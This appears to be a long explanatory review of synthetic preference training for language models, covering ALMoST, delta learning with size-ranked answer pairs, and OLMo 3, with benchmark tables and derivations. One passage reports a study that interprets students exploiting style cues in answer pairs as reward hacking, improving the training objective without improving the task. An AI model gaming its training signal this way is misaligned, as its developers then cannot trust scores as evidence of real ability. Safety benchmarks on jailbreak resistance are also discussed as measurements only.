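| OpenAssistant | Pythia 12B | 59.3 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 23.3 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 71.2 | 53.4 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 7B | 79.7 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 52.5 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | 78.0 | 89.7 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 63.3 |
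| ALMoST after fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B | 79.7 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 31.5 |
| ALMoST after PPO | LLaMA 7B | 81.4 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| ALMoST's reward model | LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 67.2 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 54.8 |

ALMoST comfortably beat Dolly-v2 and OpenAssistant, but both of those models started from Pythia, a different family of base models, so these results can't show that synthetic data is better than human demonstrations. Alpaca and the smaller Vicuna are fairer comparisons because they started from the same LLaMA model as ALMoST. ALMoST did better than Alpaca and clearly worse than Vicuna.

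Many of the differences in Static HHH scores amount to one or two questions. The percentages are consistent with 59 helpful, 58 harmless, 61 honest and 43 miscellaneous questions. On that count, PPO gained one correct answer in the helpful category, two in harmless and one in miscellaneous, and lost two in honest. The evidence that PPO improves helpfulness and harmlessness at the expense of honesty is therefore very weak. The evidence for ALMoST's lead in helpfulness is also very weak, because its top score is only one question ahead of the smaller Vicuna's. PPO's gain on TruthfulQA is better supported, at about 53 questions.

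The reward model beat the smaller Vicuna by three questions overall and scored highest of any model on honesty, so the rule that discarded "I don't know" did no visible harm on this benchmark. But the benchmark tests whether a model can choose an honest answer, and a model that can may still give dishonest ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* calls it ironic that Anthropic's models did best on honesty when they "certainly do fabricate information" in conversation.

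The same Anthropic researchers also found that showing a model a few TruthfulQA examples in its prompt raised its score much more than the HHH prompt did. They concluded that the benchmark is not a difficult alignment challenge on its own. ALMoST's higher score is still a good sign, but the model may have learned to reject popular myths without becoming much less likely to make things up.

### Human preferences

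Kim and colleagues also had three human workers compare each pair of answers to the 80 Vicuna questions. ALMoST beat Alpaca 55.0% of the time. Its win rate against Dolly-v2 is 58.8% in the body of the paper but 58.5% in the abstract, including in the version published at the EMNLP conference. The 58.8% figure is probably correct, since 47 wins out of 80 is 58.75% and no whole number of wins gives 58.5%.

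ALMoST won 25% of its comparisons with Vicuna, tied 25% and so lost half. Kim and colleagues describe their model as competitive with Vicuna despite this result, but they also say that it left significant room for improvement.

After PPO, ALMoST won 37.5% of its comparisons with the version before PPO, tied 36.3% and lost about 26%, or roughly 30 wins, 29 ties and 21 losses. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. Together with the TruthfulQA result, this makes it likely that reinforcement learning helped, but the reward model contributed most clearly by choosing demonstrations.

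The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement among "win", "tie" and "loss" were, say, 40%, the workers would have agreed about 65% of the time.

GPT-4's verdicts followed a similar pattern, with fewer ties. It also rated ALMoST, at 7 billion parameters, above versions of Alpaca, Dolly-v2 and OpenAssistant with 12 or 13 billion. But it rated Vicuna higher than the human workers did. This may be because Vicuna was trained on outputs from ChatGPT, also an OpenAI model, and may have picked up a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

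Both kinds of rater can miss mistakes in fluent answers, and the 80 questions weren't designed to test knowledge, so these results provide little evidence about ALMoST's accuracy.

### How independent ALMoST was

Kim and colleagues count only 18 human annotations behind ALMoST (ten seed prompts and eight example conversations). They compare this with about 200 for Dromedary, a project from the same month that gave a model written principles. The code they later released includes 100 seed prompts instead of ten, but even that would be a tiny amount of human work compared with InstructGPT's or Llama 2's.

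The count leaves out some human work. People adapted the HHH conversations for the model that played the user and wrote the keyword and length rules. More importantly, Stack Exchange users wrote and voted on the answers in the 20,000 pairs that trained the second filter. NAVER didn't pay these users, but the method still relies on human feedback because it depends on their votes.

The rule itself also came from people. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, describes ALMoST as summarizing human preferences into heuristic rules. The description fits because Anthropic's contractors made thousands of comparisons before anyone could claim that people prefer answers from larger models with longer prompts. A developer can reuse the rule without repeating those comparisons, but would need to check it again if the models or the task changed.

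ALMoST is poor evidence for the survey's claim that synthetic preferences can avoid biases that people introduce. The rule is based on the contractors' preferences, and the team's idea of a good answer shaped both the Faithful prompt and the filter. Some biases might have become stronger because one small team made these choices.

The claim to have used no proprietary teacher is better supported. GPT-4 was used to evaluate finished models and test the assumed ranking, but Kim and colleagues describe no step in which its judgments became training data. Much of the evidence about which parts of the method worked still depends on those judgments, so someone who distrusts them should also be less sure that the Faithful prompt was so much better than the HHH prompt.

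ALMoST did depend on Meta's models. In its later code, Llama 2 both writes the answers and serves as the student, which Meta's licence permits because the student is a Llama model.

### Harmlessness and lost abilities

ALMoST was weakest on harmlessness. After PPO, it answered 35 of the 58 harmlessness questions in Static HHH correctly, if the counts above are right. Random choice would do at least that well about one time in 13. Alpaca answered 31 correctly, the smaller Vicuna 42, and the larger Vicuna 52.

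This isn't surprising given the source of ALMoST's training signal. Anthropic's contractors in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* chose the more helpful and honest answer, and the HHH prompt included no refusals. The same paper found that larger models without the prompt produced more toxic text, so the assumption that larger models give better answers can fail on safety. With the prompt, larger models became less toxic, but that test covered only sentence completion.

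Vicuna, by contrast, could learn from ChatGPT's refusals, so the harmlessness gap may be partly due to the lack of a proprietary teacher. A developer could try to close it by adding examples of good refusals to the Faithful prompt and dangerous requests to the seed prompts. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and the size rule might not rank answers to such requests correctly, because a more capable model can give more useful instructions for a crime.

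Alignment training also weakened some of ALMoST's other abilities, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. The version trained with PPO did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Kim and colleagues report this loss and say their method may be limited because it focuses on target values such as helpfulness.

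The loss has several possible causes. ALMoST has 7 billion parameters, and earlier work had found that models with fewer than 10 billion often suffer from an alignment tax, while larger ones are less affected. LAMBADA scores also depend heavily on format. In Anthropic's experiments, changing the spacing and punctuation of the passages affected scores much more than adding the HHH prompt did. A model trained to hold conversations may also be worse at continuing a novel without having lost much knowledge. The drop on MMLU is more worrying, because ALMoST had no outside teacher to provide new facts that could compensate.

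All these scores date from the first half of 2023. The competing models are now outdated, and LLaMA-7B was weak enough that a better prompt could greatly improve its answers, which may not be true of a modern base model. A modern model's training data also probably includes a lot of chatbot text from the web, so a developer who repeated the recipe today would find it harder to claim that no proprietary model had influenced the answers.

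Kim and colleagues have released the synthetic data and most of the code needed to repeat the original experiment, but their repository still lists the reinforcement-learning code and the trained models as "TBA". The repository's script for building pairs applies only the heuristic filter, so Stack Exchange votes don't influence the pairs it produces.

Kim and colleagues never trained a reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in the size of the model that wrote them, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of the Faithful prompt. Researchers returned to the size rule in 2025, with stronger models and without the hand-written prompts.

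## Learning from the difference between two weak models: delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests whether training on pairs of answers can improve a model whose own answers are already as good as either one. The study ranks the answers in each pair only by the size of the model that wrote them.

Suppose a model explains the moon landing to six-year-olds fairly well, with one technical term per answer. Both answers in the training pair are worse than its own, since the chosen one has three such terms and the rejected one has six. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would teach the model to use three terms. Preference training on the pair might instead teach it that fewer terms are better, and it could end up using none.

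Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta. They hypothesize that preference training on some natural preference pairs makes a model better than the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so fine-tuning on it hurts or at best doesn't help. This claim is modest because it only requires that some such pairs exist. In practice, it matters much more whether developers can find them cheaply and reliably.

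### Tests with answers no better than the model's own

The first test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. Geng and colleagues removed all answers from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The remaining models included Alpaca, and the best of them was Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091. The team then trained two newer Llama models, rated 1,103 and 1,176, on the remaining answers.

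Fine-tuning the smaller of these, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. Fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. The answers came from weak models, but the rankings came from GPT-4, so this test doesn't establish that weak models can supply the whole training signal.

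The second test measured the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. The team had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of these headings, then trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | | 24.6 |
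| Fine-tuning | 3 | | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

In the fifth row, the model averaged almost six headings before training and 81.1 afterward, even though no chosen answer had more than three. Reversing the pairs lowered the average, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference in headings within each pair.

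The result also shows the danger that DPO can greatly amplify a small but consistent difference in a dataset, whether that difference is in quality or formatting. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want and no training example contained.

The third test trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model. No judge ranked the pairs, and the training data contained no answers better than the model could already write. This makes it the cleanest test of the hypothesis, but the model's average score rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

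### Replacing GPT-4o in Tülu 3

The main experiment started from Tülu 3's preference recipe, which relies heavily on strong models. As *Tulu 3* (2024) describes it, four models from a pool, sometimes including the Tülu model in training, answer each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen answer, and a random lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000.

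They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which has gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For each of the 264,806 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote the rejected one. "Instruct" means the developer has already aligned the model. Generating these answers took about 6% of the computation needed for Tülu 3's answers, and no model judged them. They also built two other datasets in the same way.

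| Model or training data | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 39.6 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 18.7 | 55.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| After Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
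| After Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| After Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| After Tülu 3's GPT-4o-judged pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare answers.

The model trained on the best size-ranked dataset did as well as the one trained on Tülu 3's dataset. Its lead of 0.4 points means little, because it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, both models average 66.1. Geng and colleagues also reported the best of five random seeds for their best configuration, following the Tülu team's practice.

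It's less clear that the chosen answers were weak. Qwen 3B and the Tülu model had nearly the same average score, but Qwen scored twice as high on MATH and was ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks. Preference training raised the Tülu model's score by an average of about 8 points on those seven, but by under 3 points on the four where Qwen was behind. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning what Qwen already did better.

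The smallest Qwen pair gives better evidence for the hypothesis. On GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B scored almost 10 points below the Tülu model and Qwen 0.5B scored only 39.2, but training on their answers still raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 79.8. A developer filtering the data by absolute quality would have discarded these answers.

The recipe also raised the score of OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an open model at the same stage of training, from 50.0 to 55.0 with answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. The preference data that OLMo's developers had built raised it to 54.8. SimPO, an alternative to DPO, raised the Tülu model's score to 62.4.

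### Pairs that helped and pairs that hurt

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, giving 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on a dataset from each pair and had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from every generator on Tülu 3's five-point scale. The Tülu model's results improved as the gap between the two generators' average scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's dataset fitted the same pattern.

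Once the model that wrote the chosen answers was about as good as the student, using a stronger one brought little further benefit. Preference training with answers from the 3B model even improved the student more than fine-tuning on answers from the 72B model. However, the student had already been fine-tuned on strong answers, so it may have had less to gain from another round.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it was before training. Their chosen answers came from Qwen 72B and their rejected answers from Qwen 32B or 14B. During training, the student became less likely to produce either kind of answer, a known problem with DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most damage when both answers are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If they are right, using the strongest available generators for both answers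 can be a mistake.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, and it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. The corresponding estimate for ALMoST was just 58%, based on two configurations that differed only in model size. Switching to GPT-4o's labels changed about a fifth of the pairs but didn't improve the student, which averaged 62.9 with those labels and 63.4 with the size rule. The size rule was accurate enough here that an expensive judge added nothing. However, agreement with GPT-4o doesn't establish agreement with people, since they cite an estimate that GPT-4 matches human annotators only about 65% of the time.

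### What the student learns from

The team read through pairs of answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B and found no single way in which the larger model was always better. In one pair, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes for the 24 pupils in class that day, including herself, and two adults. The chosen answer correctly says four cupcakes are left, while the rejected one omits the adults and says six. In another, a user asks when humans first settled. The rejected answer says there is no evidence of humans before the formation of the solar system. The chosen answer is better overall, with more detail and clearer organization, but it puts the Levant in Europe, so training on this pair also rewards a false statement.

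In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied delta learning for mathematical reasoning. They used DPO to train Nvidia's Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from s1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, to those from its 3-billion-parameter sibling, without checking any answers. This improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that the team had sorted into correct and incorrect. Fine-tuning on s1-7B's solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse, so the pattern Geng and colleagues found also appeared on problems with definite answers.

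When Lee and colleagues replaced s1-7B with stronger models and kept the same rejected solutions, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The student may already have been too good at mathematics for better solutions to help much there.

Lee and colleagues also built pairs from a single model's solutions and varied which of the two was correct. Every combination improved the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one worked best, but even the reverse helped. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Up to 5,000 pairs selected by how well each step followed from the last were as useful as the full set of 16,500. But the improvement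 from reversed pairs could also mean that part of the gain doesn't depend on which solution is preferred.

### Safety

The average can hide declines on some benchmarks. Geng and colleagues tested their students on six safety benchmarks, three of which measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The table shows the average score on those three for the generators and the student. Before preference training, the student's average was 90.1.

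| Training data | Larger generator | Smaller generator | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3's GPT-4o-judged pairs | | | 79.1 |

The dataset with the best overall results made the student easiest to jailbreak. In line with their hypothesis, Geng and colleagues suggest that the pairs trained the student to be easier to jailbreak because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. The same problem could also have affected ALMoST, because its size rule came from comparisons of helpfulness and honesty.

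This explanation doesn't fit the Llama row, where the larger model was the safer of the two but the student still lost eight points. Since Tülu 3's own data also weakened the student, Geng and colleagues suspect that the shared prompts contain too few useful examples of safe behaviour. The students refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, and the two other size-ranked datasets did less damage than Tülu 3's. A developer would still need separate safety data, and can't assume that a larger model's responses are safer.

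### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each input is a random point in $d$-dimensional space, and the task is to predict which side of a boundary it lies on. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary represents the true rule. Each model is also an arrow, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true one. The cosine of that angle is the model's alignment $\alpha$, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

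Two teachers label each point. When they agree, the pair has no effect on the student. When they disagree, training moves the student towards the better teacher's label, even if that label happens to be wrong. Averaged over many points, the student's arrow moves in the direction

$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher's arrow and $\theta_r$ the worse one's, both scaled to length one. Each teacher's arrow has a part along the true rule and a part at right angles to it, which represents the teacher's errors. Along the true rule, $v$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are.

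The errors don't disappear, though, and they do harm if they reinforce the student's own. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student's alignment, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ for the parts of the student's arrow and of $v$ at right angles to the truth. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle.$$

The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets closer to the truth, and the right side is noise. The inner product $\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$ measures how much the teachers' errors point in the same direction as the student's.

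For example, if two teachers have alignments of 0.3 and 0.1, their accuracies are about 60% and 53%. A student with an alignment of 0.7 has an accuracy of about 75%, well ahead of both. The student still improves if the useful term, 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.102, is larger than the noise term, which is 0.7 times the overlap. This holds when the overlap is below about 0.146.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, this condition is easier to meet in higher dimensions, because two random directions are then nearly always close to perpendicular. In this example, the condition holds for about two-thirds of teacher pairs in ten dimensions and 93% in a hundred. Geng and colleagues calculate that with a student at 80% and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of pairs meet the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

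The theorem explains the direction of the improvement better than its size. Even with no overlap, the student's alignment in the worked example can only rise from 0.700 to 0.704, which takes its accuracy from 74.7% to 74.9%. Training must also stop at the right moment. If it continued indefinitely, the student's arrow would end up pointing along $v$, and the student's accuracy would fall to about 55%. The Tülu model gained six points, so something beyond this mechanism probably contributed, such as Qwen's advantage in mathematics.

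Assuming that errors are random is also optimistic for language models. Two models from the same company learn from similar text and alignment data, so they share tendencies. The differences between them can be just as systematic.

### How style gives away the larger model

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. If the larger model writes the chosen answers and uses bullet points more often than the smaller one, a student could learn to recognize chosen answers by their bullet points without learning anything about quality.

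Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers with bullet points and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Someone who sees only the formatting could guess that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both answers have them or neither does. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

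If the smaller model uses more bullet points, one simply guesses the other way, so in general the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|.$$

With $p_c = 0.8$ and $p_r = 0.3$, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 56% of pairs. Both answers or neither have them in 38% of pairs, and the coin is right in half of those, or 19%. The total is 75%, which matches the formula.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between their rates of using bullet points, 0.8 and 0.3, stays the same. Averaging can also hide a gap. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points more often in mathematics (0.8 against 0.3) and less often in stories (0.3 against 0.8). If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall rates are equal and the formatting appears uninformative. But a student that can tell mathematics from stories can still guess which response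 came from the larger model 75% of the time in each.

Using a pool of generators weakens the shortcut. If a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, the style gaps partly cancel. To show that they cancel completely, Curci and colleagues have to assume that the ranking depends only on quality and that style is unrelated to quality. Real judges don't meet the first condition. The model that Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on labels based on model size, probably because GPT-4o rates longer answers higher. A dataset labelled by a judge can therefore also have a consistent style bias, but it comes from the judge rather than from the two generators' habits.

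### Single pairs against a pool and a judge

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which contained answers from a pool of models, ranked by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from two models of different sizes, treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. They did this with five pairs of models, namely Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, OLMo 2 7B and 1B, OLMo 2 32B and 1B, and Gemma 2 27B and 9B. They trained students with up to 8 billion parameters on this data. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, for the five students trained on all of these pairs.

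| Student | Original data | Average of single pairs | Nine generators without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The result is clearest for OLMo2-1B-SFT because its developers built the prompts for that model. The original data improved it on all four benchmarks, including by 7.79 points on IFEval and 6.29 on GSM8K, while the five single pairs changed its average by between −0.88 and +0.67 points. For Mistral, the choice of data made little difference, and the OLMo 2 32B and Gemma pairs slightly outperformed the original data.

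The single pairs contained style cues. The chosen answer was longer than the rejected one about 82% of the time for Qwen3 and 87% for Gemma, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K problems. They trained a simple classifier on 11 features such as bold text and numbered lists. It scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for a more extreme pair.

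During training, students also learned to tell chosen from rejected answers more accurately on single pairs than on the original data, with a gap of about 27%, but this didn't improve their benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model gets better at the training objective but not at the task. This is plausible but not proven. They treat the difference in quality as equal in both datasets, although they had replaced all the answers, and some of the new pairs may have been easier to tell apart. They also didn't remove the style cues and train again, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset.

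In their last experiment, they used nine generators to try to weaken the cues. They sorted the generators into three tiers by benchmark scores, because size no longer predicts quality across families, and always drew the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. This helped three of the four students (last column of the table), but recovered less than half of what they had lost without the original data. Most of the gain was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points on IFEval but lost an average of almost one point on the other six benchmarks.

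The logistic-regression example suggests why a pool should help. If ten pairs of teachers had the same alignments as before but unrelated errors, the errors would largely cancel, and the student's best accuracy would be about 76.3% instead of 74.9%. But the new generators also differed from the old ones in quality, and the benchmark tiers gave a different ranking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

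### Why the two papers disagree

The choice of benchmarks explains little of the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues didn't use, accounts for about a third of the Tülu model's total gain. But both teams tested mathematics, truthfulness and instruction-following. On MATH, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, the Qwen 2.5 pair improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT by about 9 points on average and OLMo-2-7B-SFT by about 6. On nearly the same tests, single model pairs left OLMo2-1B-SFT's performance unchanged.

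The strength of the rejected answers may matter more. In two of the pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the finished version of OLMo2-1B-SFT, which scores 67% on GSM8K against the student's 52%. In another pair they came from Gemma 2 9B, which scores 80%. Training on these pairs pushed the student away from answers better than its own, much as training on Qwen 72B's answers over Qwen 32B's did in the earlier study. All three pairs lowered the student's average, while the two with Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model raised it slightly. The strength of the rejected answers can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is also weaker than OLMo 2 1B Instruct on GSM8K, yet it gained most from the OLMo 2 pairs.

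The preferred and rejected answers also differ in length. In the datasets that Geng and colleagues built, the rejected answers were longer on average, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A student trained on those pairs may have learned to avoid rambling, which is useful. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached their length limit, and in most of their Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

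The teams also trained differently. Geng and colleagues used at least 100,000 pairs in batches of 32, or more than 3,000 updates, and tuned the amount of data as well as the learning rate. Curci and colleagues made 1,000 updates with batches of 128. They found that single pairs did badly at learning rates that suited the original data, and then tried lower rates too, but not for all of the earlier runs. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect poor settings. But if the method needs much more careful tuning, that would offset some of the benefit of saving $10,000 on a judge.

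Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair or either of the students that gained so much from it, so nobody has reproduced the original success or the later failure under the other team's conditions. The evidence supports testing size-ranked pairs on a particular student, or using them alongside judged data as the developers of OLMo 3 did, but not treating them as a general substitute for a pool and a judge.

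### What the models had already learned

Geng and colleagues say their recipe needs no strong supervision, but this is true only of the preference stage. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from answers written by people or by GPT-4o. Its average scores of 57.2 before preference training and 63.4 after it therefore both depend partly on human work and a proprietary model.

Alibaba and Meta had also aligned the generators, the Qwen and Llama Instruct models, before anyone used them to write pairs. Part of the difference between Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B may be that the larger model learned more from the same alignment training. If so, the student learned indirectly from the people or models that supplied that training. ALMoST relied less on earlier alignment, because base models wrote its answers and its student was also a base model. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether two base models of different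 sizes would give a useful difference.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) keeps the human input explicit by training a weak model on a set of human labels. The model then labels further pairs instead of writing the answers. Delta learning needs no new labels, so its human input is easier to overlook. It can replace GPT-4o's ratings and the large models that wrote Tülu 3's answers, but only if the developer already has two aligned models and a student that can follow instructions.

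## Size-ranked pairs in a released model: OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used size-ranked pairs to train OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters released in late 2025. It also published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can study how synthetic feedback affected the finished models. One outside group found a side effect that OLMo's benchmarks hadn't shown.

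OLMo 3 includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

### When imitation stopped helping

The 7-billion-parameter Think model first learned from about 2.27 million demonstrations, with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 supplying much of the reasoning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned a development version on answers from Qwen3-32B. Its scores fell on all ten benchmarks, and its average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train the same model to prefer those answers to ones from Qwen3-0.6B, its average rose to 72.9.

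The team suspects that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. But Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 and beat the student on every benchmark, so the student wasn't learning from two weak models. The filtering may explain some of the drop. For much of the coding and instruction-following data in the earlier demonstrations, the team kept only answers that passed tests or checks, while it filtered Qwen3-32B's answers only by topic and for mentions of other developers.

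DPO on the size-ranked pairs raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered its score on IFEval from 79.7 to 75.2. It also increased the share of AIME problems that the model could solve within 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The team also had a practical reason to use the size rule. Judging requires a varied pool of answers to compare, and reasoning is public for only a few open models. The team therefore built all 200,000 preference pairs for the Think model from the two Qwen models, without a judge.

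### Three kinds of pairs for the Instruct model

For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the team combined three kinds of pairs:

- **125,000 size-ranked pairs.** Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, both with reasoning turned off.
- **125,000 judged pairs.** Models from a large pool answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the answers.
- **10,000 multi-turn pairs.** A model extended existing prompts into conversations, and the two answers differed only in the last turn. The chosen and rejected answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or from the two Qwen models.

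At first, the judged pairs worked no better than the old data, even though the team had updated the OLMo 2 recipe with a better judge and newer generators. Ettinger and colleagues think the new generators were all so good that the two answers in a pair hardly differed. So they included answers from weak models in every set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows selected benchmarks and the average over nine.

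| Preference data | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's data | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, updated recipe | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
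| Size-ranked pairs only | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Size-ranked and judged pairs | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

Size-ranked pairs helped most with mathematics, and judged pairs did better on instruction-following. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, BigBenchHard. Without it, adding judged pairs to size-ranked ones improves the average by about 1 point instead of 2.8. The comparison doesn't test the multi-turn pairs separately, so their contribution is unknown.

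The team also addressed length, one of the style cues that Curci and colleagues later criticized. Chosen answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in both the size-ranked and the judged pairs. In the chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores, but the team preferred the shorter answers when trying out the model, and the model was better after reinforcement learning.

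### Proprietary models and undisclosed training data

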